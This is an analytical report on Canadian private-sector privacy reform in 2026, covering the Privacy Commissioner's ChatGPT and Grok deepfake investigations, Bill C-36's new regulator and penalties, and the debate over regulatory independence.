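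In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*, Dufresne (2026) said the ChatGPT investigation reinforced the need to modernize the law. It supports that conclusion only in part, because PIPEDA already applied to ChatGPT, as he acknowledged, and OpenAI agreed to changes without an order. The main failing was that the investigation took three years, and OpenAI had replaced both models under investigation by the time it ended. The power to issue orders would not have reduced that delay much, because he would still have had to investigate first.

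Grok is a better case for reform. In late December 2025, people on X began using Grok, the AI company xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs of real people into sexual images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million of these images in 11 days, including more than 23,000 of children. On January 15, 2026, Dufresne opened complaints against X Corp. and xAI.

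X Corp. and X.AI told Dufresne that users were responsible for the images they requested. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) rejected this argument because the companies had built the tool and ran it as a business. The office found that a deepfake of a real person is that person's personal information, even though what it depicts is false, and that the companies needed the person's express consent. It also found that they had broken the appropriate purposes rule.

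Dufresne recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image tool until they could show that their safeguards worked. They refused, but accepted his other recommendations, including independent audits. Because they had not yet proved the safeguards effective, he recorded the complaint as unresolved. In his June 11 *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on investigation into Grok chatbot* (2026), Dufresne said the case showed why Canada needed a new law, and asked for binding orders, fines, privacy by design and mandatory impact assessments.

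The companies' refusal is a strong argument for binding orders. But an order in June would have come five months after the worst of the abuse, and only better precautions before the launch could have prevented that abuse. The findings on those precautions are awkward for Dufresne, because both companies had already written privacy impact assessments, although PIPEDA does not require them. X Corp. had assessed an older image model and did not update its assessment until March 2026. xAI rated the occasional creation of sexualized deepfakes a "low" risk and did not separately assess the Grok account on X, which posts its images publicly.

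A legal duty to write an assessment would have changed little here unless someone could reject a bad one. Under Tegmark's proposal, an outside authority would have to approve a product before it went on sale. Dufresne did not ask for advance approval, so his version would rely on the threat of a fine to make companies take their assessments seriously.

### Bill C-15 and the wait for a new law

In the meantime the government proposed a smaller change to PIPEDA in Bill C-15, which implemented parts of the 2025 budget. The bill included a right to data mobility. At a person's request, a company would have to send the information it had collected from them to another organization. A bank customer could, for example, move years of transactions to a budgeting app. The right would apply only if both organizations belonged to a data mobility framework. The cabinet would create these frameworks by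 regulation and decide on the safeguards, technical standards and exceptions, and nobody could use the right until it had done so, even with the bill in force.

Dufresne told the industry committee on January 26 that he supported the proposal (*Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada to the House of Commons*, 2026). He said it would give people more control over their information, make it easier to change providers and help smaller companies compete. He asked the government to consult his office on the regulations.

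Michael Guglielmin, a Conservative member, asked whether Parliament should write the framework into the law instead. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 021* (2026), Dufresne left that decision to Parliament and said he had no concerns as long as the government consulted him. He had been stricter in 2023, when he objected to the cabinet's power to create exceptions under Bill C-27. But those exceptions could have weakened people's privacy, while the ones in Bill C-15 would release companies from a duty to hand over data. At the same hearing, he also asked for orders and fines, which he called "an easy fix" for Parliament.

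A week later, Dufresne told the ethics committee that the government had consulted him on its new private-sector bill and that he was pleased with the discussions. In his annual report for 2025–26, tabled on June 4, 2026, he wrote that he remained optimistic about reform and looked forward to proposals for both privacy laws. According to MLT Aikins' *Canada's new AI strategy and OPC Annual Report*, Prime Minister Carney launched the national AI strategy, *AI for All*, the same day. The strategy included a commitment to put a fundamental right to privacy into the private-sector law, one of the two measures Dufresne had singled out in October.

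The annual report also recorded 6,190 complaints under the two laws, up from about 3,400 the year before. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada's annual report highlights actions taken* (2026) lists AI-enhanced search engines as only one of several likely factors in the rise in PIPEDA complaints. Complaints under the Privacy Act rose by 62 per cent to 3,146, largely because many more people complained that federal institutions had missed the legal deadline for answering requests for personal information, a problem that a new private-sector law would not address.

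The extra complaints strained the office's budget. The government had agreed to extend the office's temporary funding for clearing backlogs by five years. But in May, Dufresne warned that the office would struggle to keep pace with technology without permanent funding, in a statement on its spending plans (Dufresne, 2026, *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada to the Standing Committee*).

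## June to December 2026: Bill C-36 gives the powers to another regulator

On June 15, 2026, four days after Dufresne used the Grok case to ask for binding orders and fines, Evan Solomon tabled Bill C-36, which provided for both. The bill would repeal PIPEDA's privacy rules and replace them with the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (PPCDA). It would also move oversight of the private sector from the OPC to a new regulator, the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, which would issue the orders and fines that Dufresne had wanted for his own office. Kris Klein told the IAPP that this transfer was "the biggest news" in the bill.

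In its comparison *Bill C-36* (2026), the law firm Fasken found that the PPCDA keeps most of the CPPA from Bill C-27, including many of the amendments the industry committee had adopted before that bill died. Companies would still need consent in most cases. They could rely on a "legitimate interest" instead if it outweighed the likely harm to the person and a reasonable person would expect the use, but not if they wanted to influence the person's behaviour or decisions. Bill C-27 would have let companies collect and use information on this basis, and Bill C-36 would let them disclose it too.

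The government did not revive AIDA, which had slowed Bill C-27 down. It instead split its AI rules between the PPCDA and Bill C-34, the social media and chatbot bill it had tabled five days earlier.

### How a case would run

Bill C-34 would create the new regulator as the Digital Safety Commission, and Bill C-36 would rename it and add privacy to its work. The cabinet would appoint the regulator's five full-time members and designate one of them as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner.

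This new commissioner would take over Dufresne's private-sector investigations. According to Gowling WLG, the commissioner could summon witnesses and enter premises, as Dufresne can now, and could also issue interim orders in urgent cases. A division made up of the commissioner and at least one other member would try to settle complaints through mediation. If a company had broken the law, the commissioner could send it a notice of contravention proposing an order and a fine. The company or the complainant could ask the commission to review the notice. The commission would make binding orders and impose fines, and appeals would go to the Federal Court.

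In the Grok case, a regulator with the power to make interim orders could have ordered the companies to suspend the image tool in January, instead of recommending it in June.

The bill has no separate tribunal, which should have pleased Dufresne, but the commission's review would serve much the same purpose. A company could contest a case before the commission, then in the Federal Court, and presumably in the two higher courts, which is as many stages as under Bill C-27. The review would also partly address David Fraser's objection to one official being both police and judge, because the commissioner would not have the final say on a contested fine. But Fraser wanted an outside judge, and the commissioner would be a member of the body reviewing the case.

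### What a company could owe

The bill has two tiers of penalties. The commission could impose an administrative monetary penalty of up to $10 million or 3 per cent of the company's gross global revenue, whichever is greater. For the most serious offences, such as knowingly failing to report a breach or knowingly defying one of the commission's orders, the maximum fine is $25 million or 5 per cent, whichever is greater. The commission could not impose these higher fines itself because they require a criminal prosecution.

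For a company with $5 million in revenue, 3 per cent is $150,000, so the $10 million maximum applies. That is twice the company's annual revenue, and the $25 million maximum for an offence is five times its revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the percentages apply instead, and the maximums are $1.5 billion and $2.5 billion. The 3 per cent exceeds $10 million when revenue is above about $333 million, and the 5 per cent exceeds $25 million when revenue is above $500 million.

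A small company would be very unlikely to face the maximum, since the regulator would have to take its size and revenue into account. Large companies would probably also pay much less than the maximum. But the second tier would expose a company like Aylo to prosecution if it knowingly defied an order from the commission.

### Automated decisions

Suppose a bank's AI system turns down a loan application. Under the PPCDA, the applicant could ask for an explanation, and the bank would have to say what type of personal information the system used, where it came from and which factors mattered most. The applicant could also write to an employee who could review the decision. The bank would not have to reverse the decision, but it would have a reason to avoid systems whose results it could not explain. It would also have to describe its use of automated systems in its privacy policy, as the law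 firm WeirFoulds notes.

These rights would apply only if the prediction, recommendation or decision could have "a legal or similarly significant effect" on the person. A refused loan should qualify, but many profiles and recommendations would not. In 2023, Dufresne objected that Bill C-27 limited explanations to decisions with a "significant impact", and Gowling WLG considers the new threshold higher. But Bill C-36 would add a right to human review, which Bill C-27 lacked. Dufresne had told the ethics committee in February that people should have a role in automated decisions.

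Fasken notes that the bill's broader exceptions to consent would also help companies that train AI models on publicly accessible information. OpenAI got into trouble for using this kind of data because it included sensitive details about people's health and opinions. The appropriate purposes rule would still apply.

### The bill against the seven priorities

Dufresne got at least part of everything on his October 2025 list, though not always for his own office.

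| Dufresne's priority | Bill C-36 | What the bill provides |
|---|---|---|
| Orders, fines and audits | Adopted, for another regulator | The new commission and its privacy commissioner would hold these powers |
| Privacy as a fundamental right | Adopted | Recognition in the purpose clause |
| Best interests of the child | Adopted in part | A factor the regulator must weigh, and stronger deletion rights for children |
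| De-identified and anonymized data | Adopted | Separate definitions and rules for each |
| Deletion and de-listing | Adopted in part | A right to deletion, but apparently no explicit right to de-listing |
| Privacy by design and impact assessments | Adopted in part | Assessments in some situations, but apparently no general duty of privacy by design |
| Information leaving Canada | Adopted | An assessment and measures to reduce risks before any transfer abroad |

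The gap on impact assessments matters most for AI. Dufresne wanted these assessments for all high-risk activities. Fasken and Gowling WLG describe only two situations in which the bill would require one: when a company relies on a legitimate interest instead of consent, and when it sends personal information out of the country. A bank that had its customers' consent and kept their data in Canada might therefore be able to introduce a risky AI system without assessing its impact first.

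The provisions on children also differ from what he requested. He wanted companies to treat a child's best interests as a primary consideration. Under the bill, the regulator would instead have to consider those interests along with six other factors. But the bill would classify all personal information about anyone under 18 as sensitive, which would affect how companies obtain consent, how long they keep the information and how well they protect it.

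Bill C-36's rules on anonymized data should please businesses. Bill C-27 would have required that nobody could ever be identified from the data by any means, which critics considered impossible to guarantee. Bill C-36 instead requires that there be "no reasonably foreseeable risk" of identification in the circumstances. This would have given Loblaw a clearer standard to meet, though still a demanding one.

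### Dufresne's response

Dufresne responded the day Solomon tabled the bill. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36* (2026), he called the bill "a pivotal step for privacy in Canada" and said he was pleased that it reflected many of his recommendations. He particularly welcomed its treatment of privacy as a fundamental right, its explicit recognition of the best interests of children, mandatory impact assessments and stronger enforcement powers.

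Dufresne was more careful about who would get those powers, writing "I note that the Bill would transfer the private-sector privacy responsibilities" without saying whether he approved. He said his office would analyze the bill and he would give Parliament his views and recommendations "in due course".

Dufresne's use of "note", right after he listed the things he welcomed, could reflect disapproval or simply caution. He had just received the bill, and an official who objects to losing part of his own job can easily look self-interested.

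As of early December 2026, Dufresne does not appear to have taken a public position on the transfer. In November, he recommended changes to another bill, C-22, which concerns the authorities' access to private data, to bring in "proportionality and necessity" (Nichols, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Bill C-22 must change to protect Canadians*).

### The dispute over the transfer

The government's main reason for the transfer is that privacy overlaps with the regulation of technology. Officials who briefed reporters gave the example of children's data, according to Unpublished's *Carney government hands new privacy provisions to yet-to-be-established digital regulator*. A rule that makes platforms design their services to suit children's ages also limits what they collect about those children, so two regulators could examine the same design. The plan drew praise and concern from experts,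 according to Global News' *How the federal government’s proposed digital regulator would work*.

The Grok case supports the government's argument. The images were a misuse of people's personal information, but they were also harmful content that a chatbot made and a social media platform spread. Dufresne could deal only with the misuse of personal information. *Canada tables Bill C-36*, by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that Bill C-34 would impose safety obligations on both platforms and chatbots. One commission could therefore deal with the whole case. Eleven days before the bill, Dufresne's own office, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, had similarly written in its annual report that issues which "used to sit in separate lanes" were converging, and had noted growing pressure for better coordination among regulators.

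But regulators can coordinate without merging. The bill would let the new commission work with the Competition Bureau, the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator and provincial authorities. Parliament could let the OPC and a separate digital safety commission work together in the same way. Dufresne had been asking for more freedom to cooperate with other regulators since 2023. Much of the OPC's private-sector work, such as the Staples and Loblaw cases, also has little to do with online safety.

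Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues that the commission would have too much to do. Its five members would set and enforce content rules for the country's largest platforms and oversee how every organization in Canada handles personal information. The OPC already struggles to keep up with complaints about companies. Privacy would have its own commissioner and division but would compete for attention with disputes over online speech, which are likely to get more publicity.

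The other objection is that the new commission would be less independent than Dufresne's office. Dufresne reports to Parliament, and the cabinet needs the approval of both houses to appoint a privacy commissioner. The cabinet would choose the new commission's members itself, and the commission would report through a minister. The digital rights group OpenMedia is campaigning to keep enforcement with Dufresne's office. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* describes the commission as reporting directly to Solomon, who is also responsible for attracting foreign investment in AI, and says that no comparable democracy merges its privacy and safety regulators in this way. Britain and Australia, for example, have a separate regulator for each.

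OpenMedia exaggerates when it describes enforcement as "under the thumb" of the minister. Reporting through a minister does not mean taking instructions from one, and Gowling WLG describes the commission as an independent regulator. But the concern about appointments is reasonable. A government that wants to attract AI companies could choose members who are reluctant to fine them, and Parliament would have no vote on the choice. The Canadian Labour Congress had a similar concern about the official who would have supervised AIDA.

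Bill C-36 would require the regulator to consider the purpose of the act, which includes the fundamental right to privacy, but also economic growth, competition, innovation and Canada's trade obligations. OpenMedia objects to this balancing. None of these factors gives privacy the priority over commercial aims that Dufresne had asked for in 2023, so the regulator's decisions would depend heavily on who its members were.

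Parliament could keep the single commission and require parliamentary approval of its members, which would help with independence but not with the workload. Keeping private-sector privacy at the OPC would deal with both, but the government would then need another way to handle cases like Grok.

### When the law might take effect

The House of Commons rose for the summer three days after Solomon tabled the bill. In late August, the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), the official page tracking the bill, still showed no activity at second reading, when members first debate a bill in principle. The House was due back on September 21, and Gowling WLG expected the debate to begin in the fall. The bill would then go through committee study and a final vote in the House, followed by the whole process in the Senate.

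Geist estimates that the law would take effect around 2030, as reported in Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). The estimate is unofficial but plausible. The commission could take up to 18 months to set up after royal assent, according to BetaKit's *With update to Canada’s privacy laws, feds are building a “super-regulator”*, and officials plan to phase in the change. If Parliament passed both bills by the middle of 2028, the commission might be ready at the end of 2029. Bill C-27 spent two and a half years in the House without leaving committee. The law could take effect sooner if Parliament moved faster, but problems with Bill C-34 would delay it.

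Dufresne's seven-year term ends in 2029, though the government could reappoint him. If Geist is right, Dufresne will spend the rest of this term enforcing PIPEDA with his current powers.

### What the OPC would keep

The OPC would still oversee compliance with the Privacy Act, and Solomon confirmed that the office would concentrate on how the federal government handles personal information. It would lose about half of its complaints, and it would also lose its investigations of companies such as OpenAI and X. Those investigations have given Dufresne most of his influence over AI.

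The government is also reviewing the Privacy Act. The Treasury Board Secretariat, the department that oversees federal administration, published a consultation paper, *2026 Review of the Privacy Act*. In an August 5 submission, Dufresne supported most of the proposals, including recognizing privacy as a fundamental right and creating a legal duty to assess risks. He wanted that duty to cover high-impact AI systems and any use of personal information to train AI models, which is more than Bill C-36 appears to require of companies. The review was still in consultation in August.

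Dufresne objected strongly to two proposals. One would move people's requests to see their own government files into the Access to Information Act, which the Information Commissioner oversees. In the submission, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada argued that people would then have to deal with "two laws and two regulators instead of one", and that this could weaken their right to privacy. He suggested an agreement between the offices to direct complaints to the right place.

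That argument may hint at what Dufresne thinks of Bill C-36, which would also divide responsibility for privacy between two regulators, but he did not mention the bill when he made the argument. Someone with one problem at one department might need both regulators under the Treasury Board's proposal, whereas most people would need only one under Bill C-36, because one regulator would handle complaints about companies and the other complaints about the government.

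In the other proposal, the Treasury Board suggested letting Dufresne order a federal institution to write and publish a plan for correcting its practices. He could go to court if the institution did not carry out the plan, but the institution would decide what the plan contained and how long it would take. Dufresne warned that this "would risk replacing one non-binding mechanism with another". He asked for the power to order compliance with the law itself, as a last resort after an investigation and an attempt to settle. Bill C-36 would give the new commission that power over companies, but the Treasury Board did not propose giving Dufresne the same power over federal institutions.
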